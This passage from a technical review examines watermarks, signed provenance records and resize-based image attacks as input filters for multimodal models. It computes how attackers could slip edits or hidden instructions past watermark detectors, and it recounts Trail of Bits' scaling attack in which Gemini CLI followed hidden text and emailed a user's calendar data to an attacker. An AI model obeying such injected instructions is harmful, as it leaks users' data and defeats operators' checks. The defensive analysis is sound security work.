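The digit-preserving attacker knows the whole method except for the secret key, and so can't tell which 5 of the 16 coefficients matter or whether the reference bit is the second-last or third-last digit. So the attacker reads the last three binary digits of all 16 rounded numbers in every block from the marked image and keeps them unchanged. The detector then accepts the result every time.

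But two numbers with the same last three binary digits differ by a multiple of 8. If the stored number is 9, the nearest alternatives are 1 and 17. With a step of 10, the coefficient must therefore stay near 90 or jump to around 10 or 170, so an attacker can't move it from 90 to 115. Smaller changes within the rounding interval are of little use, because the classifier receives the rounded version of an accepted image. Sun and Yang conclude that preserving the digits essentially undoes the perturbation, which explains why at most 1.5% of these images changed the classification.

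We can check this with the usual JPEG table, where the steps for these 16 coefficients range from 10 to 40 at quality 50. If no pixel moves by more than 8 levels, no coefficient can move by more than 64. For a rounded number to change by 8, its coefficient must move by more than seven steps, which is at least 70. An attacker who stays within the pixel limit therefore has to leave all 16 numbers in every block unchanged.

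The calculation also shows why the reference bit matters. Without it, the attacker would need to preserve only the last digit, and the numbers could change by 2 instead of 8. The attacker could easily make a change of about 20 at 8/255.

At 16/255, a common budget in attacks on multimodal models, a coefficient can move by up to 128. This makes some jumps of eight steps possible, but each would use most of the block's budget on a single wave pattern.

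### Colour and fine detail

Sun and Yang's attacker optimised the perturbation first and restored the digits afterwards. The optimisation didn't account for the restoration, which undid most of its work. A more capable attacker would keep the 16 protected numbers fixed throughout and look for a perturbation in the rest of the image. That leaves both colour channels and 48 finer luminance coefficients in every block, none of which carry any of the watermark.

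Sun and Yang placed the watermark at low frequencies because FGSM changed those most. But FGSM was free to change any frequency, and an attack that had to avoid the low ones might still succeed. Bryniarski and colleagues defeated other detectors by accounting for them throughout the attack's optimisation.

Changing only the colour of an image can be enough to fool a classifier. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) left the luminance of each pixel unchanged and shifted the colour information slightly across the image. The altered versions of 903 colourful photographs fooled the Inception-v3 classifier up to 96.1% of the time. When 77 people compared originals with altered copies, they judged 78% of the pairs to be identical, against 87% of pairs that really were identical.

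Aydin and colleagues did not test images with the Waterloo watermark, so we can only reason about whether their attack would pass the detector and still work. JPEG usually stores colour at lower resolution and with larger quantization steps than luminance, which would remove part of the perturbation. Other research also suggests that colour is less suited to an attack than luminance. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020) found more perturbation in luminance than in either colour channel for each of 5,000 images. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation* (2023) reports that moving more of a perturbation into the colour channels made it less effective on other models. That reduced effectiveness would matter to an attacker without access to the target model, but Sun and Yang's attackers have full access.

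The designer could mark the colour channels too, but this would distort the image more. Discarding colour is simpler, but when Aydin and colleagues converted their photographs to greyscale, the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 79.5%.

### A changed digit on a large page

The 1% limit applies to the whole image, which suits perturbations that spread over every block. Local edits are at least as important for a multimodal model that reads documents, and the limit is much too loose for them.

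An A4 scan of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels has 25,650 blocks and carries 102,600 watermark bits, and the detector accepts up to 1,026 wrong bits. If someone paints over a block, about half of its four bits will still be right by chance. An attacker could therefore replace around 500 blocks, or 2% of the page, before the detector rejected the image. That is enough to change a digit in an invoice total, which covers perhaps six blocks, or to add a written instruction to the model, since a full line of 12-point text covers 300 to 400.

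This is a calculation, since Sun and Yang tested only perturbations. It assumes that the attacker edits the file without disturbing the other blocks, for example by saving it with the same JPEG settings. Stricter thresholds would help detect the line of text, because at 0.25% the detector would tolerate only about 130 replaced blocks, but they would not help detect the changed digit.

A detector could deal with both by checking where the errors are. If the image has been recompressed at most once, wrong bits should be rare and scattered, so a dozen in six neighbouring blocks would stand out. Newer watermarks already try to locate edits this way. According to *VeriOrigin* (2026), EditGuard hides easily damaged data across the image to find altered regions and adds a robust watermark to record the source. VeriOrigin also aims to recover the original image exactly if the channel is lossless.

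*RecoverMark* (2026) warns that such schemes often assume that the person editing the image doesn't know about the fragile watermark. An attacker who knows about it can destroy it across the whole image with a simple filter or an image generator, which makes the map of altered regions useless. This is less of a problem for a tamper seal that rejects every image without an intact mark, because damaging the watermark of a malicious image only gets that image rejected. An attacker can still get an honest image rejected by damaging its watermark.

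### Marking before the attack

The watermark can only reveal changes made after it was added. Sun and Yang suggest using it in factory quality-control cameras and self-driving cars, where the same organisation controls the camera and the model. *Steganalysis of Semi-fragile Watermarking Systems* describes similar schemes that mark an image immediately after capture and tolerate only JPEG compression.

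*NOWA* (Vargas, Lopez et al., 2025) moves the marking even earlier, into the lens system. Its prototype camera has a patterned mask in the aperture that leaves an invisible trace as the image forms, and software can later find altered pixels by looking for inconsistencies in that trace. Malicious software on the device therefore has no opportunity to change the picture between capture and marking.

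Neither method helps if the attack is already in the scene when the camera photographs it. Someone can hold up a sign with an instruction to the model, or stick a printed adversarial patch on a wall, and the camera will mark a genuine photograph of the attack. A server that marks uploads when they arrive has the same problem, because the mark also covers any perturbation or text already in them. If a company marked emailed invoices at its mail server, the mark would reveal later tampering inside the company, but not anything the sender had changed or added.

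Images without a mark are a bigger obstacle for public services. An unmarked image matches about half of the expected bits by chance, so the detector rejects it. *StableGuard* (2025), which describes a watermark for AI-generated images, places unmarked images outside its scope and conservatively treats them as "fully tampered". This rule would reject almost every upload to a chatbot that accepts photos from any phone. If the chatbot accepted unmarked images, an attacker could evade the check by submitting one.

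Resizing and cropping also break the watermark. The detector needs the original grid of 8-by-8 blocks, and a picture shrunk by 14% no longer has it. An operator must check an image before resizing it for the model, and the check works only if no app or website has already resized the image. Sun and Yang handled this correctly in their tests by checking each image at its original size and giving the attacker access to the resizing step as part of the classifier. A perturbation designed to take effect only after shrinking would still have to change pixels in the marked image, which could flip bits.

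### Who holds the key

The encoder and the detector use the same secret key. Anyone who steals it can mark a malicious image, or perturb a genuine one and then repair its watermark. If a manufacturer puts the same key in every camera, opening one device could be enough to compromise them all. Every company that wants to check images also needs a copy of the key.

If the key and the watermark bits are the same for every image, an attacker may not need to steal them. The detector reads only digits that the digit-preserving attacker already knows how to find, so copying the last three binary digits of all 16 numbers from each block of a marked image into another image of the same size would transfer the watermark. This would move many coefficients by up to four steps and leave visible blotches, but large lettering might remain readable. Sun and Yang don't test this or say whether the secret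 changes with every image. Changing it would prevent the transfer, but the detector would then need a reliable way to match each image to its secret.

Public-key cryptography avoids sharing the secret with verifiers. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) presents a watermark that anyone can check but that provably cannot be forged without the private key, though its robustness is limited. A more robust design ties the signature to an embedding of the image, but with current embedding models, attackers can give two different images nearly the same embedding. The seal would then rely on the same kind of vulnerable encoder it is meant to protect.

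A closed system may not need a watermark. If nothing recompresses the image between camera and model, the camera can attach a message authentication code, a short string computed from the file and a shared key. Any change to the file, including a single altered digit or a change in colour, makes the code invalid. *Signing Right Away* (2025) cites October 2024 specifications from the MIPI Alliance, an industry group, for end-to-end protection of image data from car cameras. The watermark's extra uncertainty is justified mainly where recompression is unavoidable or software strips attached data from the file.

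### Neural watermarks against face swaps

More recent semi-fragile watermarks use neural networks to write and read the bits, and most target deepfakes. In *FaceSigns*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022) trained one network to hide a 128-bit message in a photo of a face and another to recover it. They trained the networks so that the message could be recovered after harmless edits such as blur, JPEG compression, resizing and colour changes. They also simulated tampering by removing most of the watermark around the eyes, nose and lips, and trained the networks to get the message wrong in those cases.

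They compared the result with StegaStamp, a robust watermark. Guessing would recover 50% of the bits:

| Edit | Bits recovered, StegaStamp (%) | Bits recovered, FaceSigns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| Three Instagram filters | 99.4–99.8 | 97.4–99.3 |
| Face swap with SimSwap | 98.3 | 64.9 |
| Face swap with FSFT | 97.4 | 52.2 |
| Face swap with FaceSwap | 97.4 | 31.8 |

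StegaStamp's message stayed readable after a face swap, so it can't serve as a tamper seal. FaceSigns separated harmless edits from face swaps with an AUROC of 99.6%. After a swap, it recovered only 31.8% of the message bits, below the 50% expected by chance, because its training rewarded wrong bits instead of unreadable ones.

Neekhara and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the watermark. When they copied the watermark pattern from 100 images onto 100 others, the decoder recovered only 17.6% of the bits, so a simple transfer fails. They argue that an attacker can't learn much from querying the decoder if it answers only "authentic" or "manipulated". *Fraternal Twins* (2017) gives reason to doubt this, because it describes attacks that repeatedly modify an image and need only a detector's verdict on whether the watermark is present. One such attack has worked against several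 watermarks. An attacker who starts with an authentic face photo could keep trying edits until one meaningfully alters the photo and still passes, though Neekhara and colleagues did not test this.

In *DeepForgeSeal*, Fernando, Fookes and Sridharan (2025) trained a watermark against an artificial opponent that learned which combinations of edits would break it. They write the message into the image's CLIP embedding, so the watermark depends more on the image's meaning than on exact pixel values. The detector classified 92% to 99% of images correctly across six deepfake methods and two collections of celebrity photos. In their tests, FaceSigns recovered only 87% of the bits after JPEG compression and 72% after cropping, which was worse than in its original evaluation.

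The success of these watermarks against deepfakes makes them unpromising as a filter for adversarial images. FaceSigns treats an Instagram filter as harmless, although it usually changes pixel values much more than a typical adversarial perturbation does. In DeepForgeSeal, Fernando and colleagues even included two learned methods for removing watermarks among the harmless edits, and they recovered 98% and 99% of the bits afterwards. They count this as a success because the face is still the same. A filter for multimodal models should flag pixel changes optimised to deceive a neural network, even if a person would see no difference.

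DeepForgeSeal might still react to some of these attacks by accident. Its detector reads the watermark from the CLIP embedding, and several open multimodal models use CLIP as their image encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* describes an attack that uses only the encoder to compute perturbations that move an image's embedding towards that of another image. A large enough move could also damage the watermark. Fernando and colleagues did not test this, and an attacker who could query the detector might find a perturbation that leaves the watermark readable.

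Tying a watermark to a caption of the image creates a similar dependence. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) notes that attackers can manipulate model-generated captions and that researchers have bypassed one caption-based watermark, SEAL.

### Multimodal models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a tamper-seal watermark on images entering a multimodal model. Recent work with similar names protects other things. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), for example, marks the text a model writes so that its provider can later recognise it. It does not check the incoming image, and according to the paper, the watermark is not meant to prove that an answer is correct or safe.

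*KVMARK* (2026) is closer to the Waterloo scheme. It protects systems in which AI agents pass each other their cached internal state instead of text. Each agent writes a fragile, keyed watermark into the state before sending it, and a separate program verifies the watermark before the next agent uses the state. As in Sun and Yang's factories, one operator controls both the marking and the checking, so the system can reject everything without a valid mark.

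A test of the Waterloo scheme on a multimodal model would have to use documents as well as photographs. The detector forwards the rounded version of each image it accepts, and rounding at quality 50 could blur small print, which an object classifier doesn't need to read. The test would also have to include edits to single words and digits, because the threshold that worked for perturbations on ImageNet would let many of these through.

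## Origin marks and signed metadata: SynthID and Content Credentials

The Waterloo seal works only if the operator controls the camera or server that marks the image. Most services that run multimodal models receive images from strangers, but many of these images already carry evidence of their origin. Image generators from Google and OpenAI embed an invisible watermark called SynthID, and some cameras, editing programs and generators attach a signed record called Content Credentials. Both give evidence of an image's origin, which helps an input filter only where that origin is relevant to the image's safety.

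### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID is a robust watermark that Google announced in 2023. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app uses it to determine whether Google's models generated or edited an image. OpenAI now uses SynthID too, and one of its help pages describes a positive result as a sign that OpenAI tools generated or exported the content. A mark therefore doesn't mean that the whole picture is synthetic. For example, someone may have used an AI tool to straighten a genuine photo of a receipt.

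Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks. The encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished image, and the decoder gives a score for the presence of that pattern. Because the encoder doesn't depend on how the image was made, Google can use one watermark for all its generators. Training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise

E[*ℓ*(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + *ℓ*(*g*(*t*(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

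Here *t* is a random edit, such as a crop or JPEG compression. The first loss term penalises missed marks, the second penalises false alarms, and *d* measures how different the marked image looks from the original. This training objective closely resembles expectation over transformation, which attackers use to make perturbations survive preprocessing. Both methods optimise a small pixel change so that it still has the intended effect on a neural network after the image is edited.

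The watermark can also carry a payload, a hidden message that distinguishes between generators or customers. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel image. Detecting the mark and reading the payload are separate tasks, so the decoder may detect the mark even if editing has damaged some of the message.

### How the detector reaches a decision

Gowal and colleagues explain how to set a threshold, though not which thresholds Google's own services use. They compare the new image's score with the scores of calibration images, some marked and some not. With *n* unmarked calibration images, they compute

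ρ₀ = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, ρ₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. An operator who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would report a mark. A similar calculation with the marked images shows whether the score is too low for a marked image. If the score is plausible for both groups, the detector can abstain. The error rates hold only if the calibration images resemble the ones the service receives, so an operator who checks screenshots would need screenshots in the calibration set.

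Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of edit, and set the threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest edits. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% at the harshest settings. The best competing watermark, WAM, detected 90.62% and 83.37% under the same conditions. Google chose the edits and tested its own product, but the margin over WAM is large.

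At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them as watermarked. Google may use a stricter threshold in its own products.

### How Content Credentials bind a record to an image

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed assertions about an image's origin, edits and any use of AI.

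To create a manifest, a camera or program computes a cryptographic hash of the image data and stores it with assertions such as "this program cropped the picture". It then signs the record and attaches a certificate that names the signer. A verifier recomputes the hash, checks the signature and checks the certificate against a list of trusted ones.

If the hash covers the pixel data, any perturbation added after signing will break the match, however well the attacker has optimised it, but so will harmless recompression.

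*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, points out that C2PA's only security claims are that verifiers can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain bits of the file. The standard doesn't guarantee that verifiers will detect changes elsewhere in the file, including in other metadata, or that two verifiers will agree about the same image. The first gap matters little to a model that receives only pixels, but a program that reads a date or location from unprotected metadata could get a false value.

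A filter also has to interpret the verifier's result correctly. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, lists four states for a record: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. In C2PA's terminology, a valid record passes the cryptographic checks, while a trusted one also has a certificate that the verifier recognises. The distinction matters because people can issue themselves a certificate in any name.

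The same service returns "detected" or "not detected" for Content Credentials, but this result covers only AI images from OpenAI. A correctly signed camera photo and a broken record both produce "not detected", so a filter must also read the record's state and signer.

### Recovering a stripped record

Websites and messaging apps often remove an image's metadata, and a screenshot never includes it. A watermark can help recover the manifest if its payload contains an identifier and the signer keeps a copy of the manifest in a database. The verifier reads the identifier from the pixels and looks up the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining watermarks and signed metadata in this way, because a watermark holds less information than metadata but lasts longer.

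C2PA calls such a link a soft binding. As *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* explains, a perceptual hash can serve the same purpose. Such a hash stays similar as long as the picture looks similar.

A record recovered through a watermark is weaker evidence than an attached one whose hash still matches the image. If an attacker takes a screenshot of a newspaper's signed and watermarked photo and adds a perturbation, the watermark may still lead to the newspaper's record, but that record describes the original photo. The hash no longer matches, but it wouldn't match after a harmless screenshot either, so the mismatch can't show whether the attacker changed anything that matters.

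Soft bindings also give attackers a new target. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on collisions, in which an attacker creates an image that matches someone else's soft binding and so is linked to a legitimate provenance history.

### Adoption in 2026

By May 2026, Google had put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. In October, gen-ai.news reported that Google's count had risen to 180 billion (*Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

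In May, OpenAI added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, alongside the Content Credentials it had used since 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Content Credentials carry more detail, but the watermark can remain detectable when the metadata is lost. Google opened its detection website to everyone on 7 October (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site detects marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

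Content Credentials have also spread among cameras. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to include them. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to add them in its built-in camera app. Nemecek and colleagues also list Sony and Nikon cameras and Adobe Photoshop as supporting them.

Running these checks on every upload is still hard. OpenAI's service accepts one file per request and has strict rate limits, though organisations can apply for higher ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google's public website doesn't allow bulk queries. Google also offers businesses a detection service through its cloud platform and suggests using it to prevent insurance fraud.

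### What an input filter can conclude

A valid SynthID mark is poor evidence that an image is unperturbed. An attacker can download a marked image, perturb it and upload the result. Gowal and colleagues did not report tests with perturbations aimed at a multimodal model, but their mark almost always survived noise, compression and colour filters. Many such edits change pixels more than an 8/255 perturbation does.

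An attacker can also put the attack into the image before the generator marks it. For example, they could have a participating generator produce a picture of a web page or street sign that contains an instruction for the target model. The mark would be genuine, but it would not make the instruction any less effective.

Content Credentials, like the Waterloo seal, can't reveal an attack that was already in the scene the camera photographed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that verification can't establish that a scene is true or reveal events that nobody recorded. A filter could still use the signer's identity to whitelist images from certain companies.

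Origin matters more when the image serves as evidence. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) gives the example of a document image that may be harmless as a template but can lead to a transfer of funds if someone presents it as a payment record. If an employee submits a supposed photo of a restaurant receipt and the detector finds an AI mark, that is a good reason for the expense system to ask for the original. The system shouldn't reject the claim automatically, because the employee may only have used an AI tool to make a crumpled receipt legible.

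### When the mark and the record disagree

Watermark consistency means that the watermark, the signed metadata and the source the uploader claims all agree. Nemecek and colleagues showed why a filter should check all three together.

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then attached two records to copies of each image. One identified the picture as AI-generated. The other listed only an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, as C2PA allows. Both records passed the cryptographic checks. When the researchers submitted an image to the public Content Credentials Verify website, the site labelled it AI-generated with the honest record and human-edited with the misleading one. In both cases, the only warning was that the site did not recognise the researchers' certificate.

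Nemecek and colleagues then checked the watermark and the record together on 3,500 test images. Some had no mark or no record. For 1,500 of the images, the researchers had compressed or cropped the marked picture, or simulated a screenshot of it, before signing it. The combined check classified every image correctly.

This perfect result was not hard to achieve, because the check only compares two outputs and the watermark was easy to read. Every marked image kept at least 90% of its watermark bits, while the detector needed 75%. All the test images came from an AI generator, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag a real photo. If someone improved a real photo with an AI tool and the next program recorded only "edited", the check would classify the photo as an "authenticated fake".

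A filter that checks for an AI-origin mark could interpret the combinations as follows:

| AI-origin mark | Signed record | Claimed source | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Trusted, discloses AI | AI image | Consistent. A participating tool probably made or edited the image. |
| Present | Trusted, lists only a camera or ordinary edits | Photograph | Contradictory. AI use may be undisclosed, or the mark may be false or forged. Ask for the original. |
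| Present | Absent | Photograph | An AI tool probably processed the image. The extent of the changes is unknown. |
| Present | Invalid | Any | Ignore the record. The mark still suggests that an AI tool was involved. |
| Absent | Trusted, from a camera | Photograph by the named signer | Consistent. The data covered by the hash has not changed since signing. |
| Absent | Trusted, discloses AI | AI image | The record supports the claim. The generator may not use this mark, or someone may have removed it before signing. |
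| Absent | Trusted, names a different signer | Any | The record contradicts the claimed source. |
| Absent | Valid, but signer not recognised | Any | The data covered by the hash matches the record, but the signer's identity is unconfirmed. |
| Absent | Invalid | Any | Someone or some program changed the file or damaged the record. The origin is unknown. |
| Absent | Absent | Any | No conclusion. |

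The filter can't establish that the image is safe to act on in any of these cases. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an attack either. For example, the sample response in OpenAI's documentation has a trusted OpenAI record but no detected SynthID mark.

If the watermark detector abstains, the filter should treat the mark as unknown and rely on the other evidence.

### Removing and forging a watermark

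Strong but ordinary image damage can destroy many watermarks. In *Evaluating Durability*, Qiu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four older watermarks on pictures from eight generators. They applied 20 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, simulated snow and rotation, each at five strengths. Detection accuracy fell by 63% to 92% of its original value, depending on the watermark and the generator. For StegaStamp on Stable Diffusion images, it fell from 82% to 19%.

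Gowal and colleagues got much better results for StegaStamp, detecting about 72% of marked images across all their randomly chosen edits and all of them after noise or a loss of quality. The severity of the damage probably explains much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7 decibels for StegaStamp on Stable Diffusion images. If this compares the damaged images with the originals, the typical error is about 109 of the 255 brightness levels. Rotation can cause errors this large and leave an image recognisable, but few people would upload images altered this much.

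Attackers have better ways to remove a watermark. In a regeneration attack, an image generator reconstructs the picture and may leave out the mark. Nemecek and colleagues report that the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal competition used this approach against several kinds of mark while keeping visual quality high. They also cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends stress-testing any mark in the pixels with diffusion-model edits.

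DiffPure rebuilds images in a similar way and could erase watermarks, so an operator should check for them before using it to remove perturbations.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID against weaker regeneration methods and say they made it robust to these, but their published detection rates cover ordinary edits, not deliberate removal. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources, partly by keeping the models private and limiting queries to the detector.

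An attacker can also forge a mark by perturbing an unmarked image until the decoder reports one, or by copying the pattern from a marked image. SynthID's training discourages copying by making the pattern depend on the picture. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a numerical fingerprint of every generated image and accepting a mark only if the image's fingerprint matches a stored one. This would require a large database, and accidental matches would become more common as it grew.

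An attacker may be able to discredit an authentic photograph without forging anything. If an AI tool marks every image it exports, uploading the photograph and requesting a tiny edit would produce a copy with a real mark. Microsoft describes a similar scenario in which a signed record is accurate but misleading.

Whether removal or forgery is the bigger threat depends on how the filter treats marks. A filter that rejects AI-marked images gives attackers a reason to remove marks, while one that trusts marked images gives them a reason to forge marks or get real ones from a participating generator.

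### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

A mark can be missing for many innocent reasons. The image may come from an ordinary camera, an older AI model or a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Editing may have weakened the mark. Gowal and colleagues also mention the option of leaving nearly uniform images unmarked, because a pattern would be hard to hide in them. An image with one line of instructions on a plain white background could come close to being that uniform.

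Suppose 200 of 1,000 uploads are AI-generated, 120 of these come from generators that watermark their output, and the detector finds 95% of those watermarks. It will flag 114 images. The remaining 886 still include 86 AI-generated ones, so a negative result only lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 20% to just under 10%. This assumes that nobody is trying to evade the detector. An attacker can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark, or type the instruction into a document and take a screenshot.

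Missing Content Credentials are just as inconclusive. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that an authenticator could treat their absence as suspicious only if both synthetic and ordinary content carried them. This would also require cooperative participants and widespread infrastructure to preserve the records. A company that receives images only from its own signing cameras can meet these conditions, but the operator of a public chatbot can't.

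Detectors of adversarial images may also mistake an invisible watermark for an attack, because both are small, computed changes to an image's pixels. The tests of DE-FIVE and VALD used photographs from collections older than SynthID, so they don't show whether either detector would make this mistake with SynthID's watermark.

### Logos as adversarial perturbations

People can add visible marks as easily as they can crop them out. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI images in August 2026, while keeping SynthID. A visible logo is therefore weak evidence of where an image came from, and it can also be an attack.

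Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, fooled image classifiers by placing semi-transparent university and conference logos on photographs. They blended each logo pixel *W* with the photo pixel *H* beneath it:

result = (α*W* + (255 − α)*H*) / 255

They searched only for the logo's position and its opacity α, which could range from 100 to 200. At α = 100, a black logo darkens a pixel from 200 to about 122. This is almost ten times the change that a budget of 8/255 allows, but a viewer would probably take it for an ordinary copyright mark. The search needed only the probabilities that the classifier returned.

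The attack changed the predicted class of up to 60% of ImageNet photos on ResNet101, a standard classifier, using a conference logo scaled to a quarter of the available size. Jia and colleagues say they used 1,000 images, but 29 of the 30 success rates they list for different search settings match a sample of 160. If the sample was 160, the true rate could easily differ by several percentage points.

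They counted any wrong class as a success and did not test multimodal models, so the result doesn't show that a logo could make a model follow an instruction. It does show that an operator shouldn't exempt logos from inspection just because they look like normal parts of a picture. A generator that always puts the same logo in the same corner at the same opacity would leave an attacker much less to optimise, but an uploader can paste any logo anywhere.

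## Instructions that appear when an image is shrunk: the Gemini attacks and ScaleGuard

A valid signature can confirm that a file hasn't changed since signing, but many services shrink the image after that check. An attacker can prepare an image so that the service's software produces the harmful version when it shrinks the file. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues demonstrated such an image-scaling attack with a picture of sheep that became a picture of a wolf when scaled down (Bentham's Gaze, *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms*, 2021). When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced a defence, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had yet reported a real case.

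The early attacks targeted image classifiers and could only cause a wrong label, but a multimodal model can read a sentence hidden in the image and act on it.

### The Gemini CLI case

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's Gemini models from a command line. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets a model operate other software. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless at full size. When software shrank the image, an instruction became readable, and the model followed it, sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. According to Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, it helped the attack that Gemini CLI showed no preview of the shrunk image and that the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every tool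 call automatically.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on these products:

- Gemini's web interface
- the Gemini API, used through a separate command-line tool called llm
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. The attackers first had to find out how each product shrank its images, which they did by uploading test patterns, such as checkerboards and circles, and studying the distortions. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that other products are probably vulnerable too.

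Google reportedly disagreed that this was a security vulnerability. According to AllMind AI's news summary, *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, Google said the attack doesn't work in its default, secure configuration because users must first override a safety setting. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, in which the "default configuration" was the one for Zapier. But Google's answer covers only the step from reading the instruction to sending the data, not the difference between the picture the user sees and the one the model receives.

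Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking images. If a service has to shrink them, it should show the user the smaller version, even in command-line tools. The company considers secure system design, including explicit confirmation before sensitive tool calls, the strongest defence. It advises against relying on whichever shrinking method seems least vulnerable.

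### How shrinking reveals a hidden picture

The simplest shrinking method, nearest neighbour, copies some pixels and ignores the rest. To shrink an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, it copies one pixel from every four-by-four block. An attacker can therefore determine the whole image the model receives by changing only one in 16 of the original pixels.

On a white page, an attacker could blacken the copied pixel in each block where a letter should appear. At a normal viewing distance, the eye blends the 16 pixels, so the block's brightness seems to fall from 255 to about 239, a very pale grey. The shrunken image that the model receives has solid black letters on white.

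This is a case of aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart produce a pattern that differs from the original. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, copying every second pixel gives a black row, or a white one if the copying starts one pixel later. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples must be at least twice as frequent as the finest pattern in the signal. The alternating row repeats every two pixels, so it needs a sample at every pixel.

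Averaging prevents this trick because an attacker can make the averaged pixel dark only by darkening the block overall, which a person can also see. However, averaging also erases the difference between pairs such as (100, 100) and (150, 50), which both become 100, so an image can contain something that a person sees and the model doesn't.

### Which pixels matter

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why so many shrinking methods are vulnerable. Most methods compute each new pixel from a small window of old ones. If the window is narrower than the distance between windows, the pixels in the gaps have no effect. The share *r* of pixels that affect the result has an upper limit:

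*r* ≤ (σₕ σᵥ) / (βₕ βᵥ)

Here β is the factor by which the image shrinks and σ is the width of the window in pixels, each measured horizontally and vertically. These are the limits for an image that shrinks by a factor of eight in both directions, based on the versions of three common software libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined:

| Method | Window in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pixels used, at most | Window in Pillow | Pixels used, at most |
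|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1.6% | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 6.3% | 16 | All |
| Bicubic | 4 | 25% | 32 | All |
| Area (plain averaging) | 8 | All | 8 | All |

Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the shrinking factor grows, while the other two libraries keep them fixed. With a fixed window, an attacker can improve the chance of success by uploading a larger image, because a smaller share of its pixels then affects the shrunken version. For bicubic shrinking, doubling the factor from 8 to 16 reduces that share from 25% to about 6%.

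Quiring and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of ImageNet photographs, hiding one in the other, and asking 36 people to identify what they saw. Most participants missed the hidden picture with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the shrinking factor exceeded five, but participants always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

### Preventing the attack

Quiring and colleagues recommended area scaling because it gives every pixel equal weight. The two attacks they designed against it always made the classifier recognise the hidden picture, but overwrote so much of the cover picture that the hidden one became visible.

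For services that need another shrinking method, they proposed a selective median filter. It replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of surrounding pixels that the method will ignore, which removes the hidden picture from the output. The filter restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of the attack images and preserved it for about 99% of unaltered photographs. To get past it, an attacker had to change around 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and even changing 20% left obvious traces. A faster version uses a random neighbour instead of the median, but it restored only 88% to 98% of the classifications.

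These results concern one photograph hidden in another, which is harder than hiding a sentence because text only needs enough contrast to be legible. Trail of Bits hid text in large dark areas of its cover pictures, where bicubic shrinking turned the background red and left the letters black. The user study therefore doesn't show how often people would notice hidden text.

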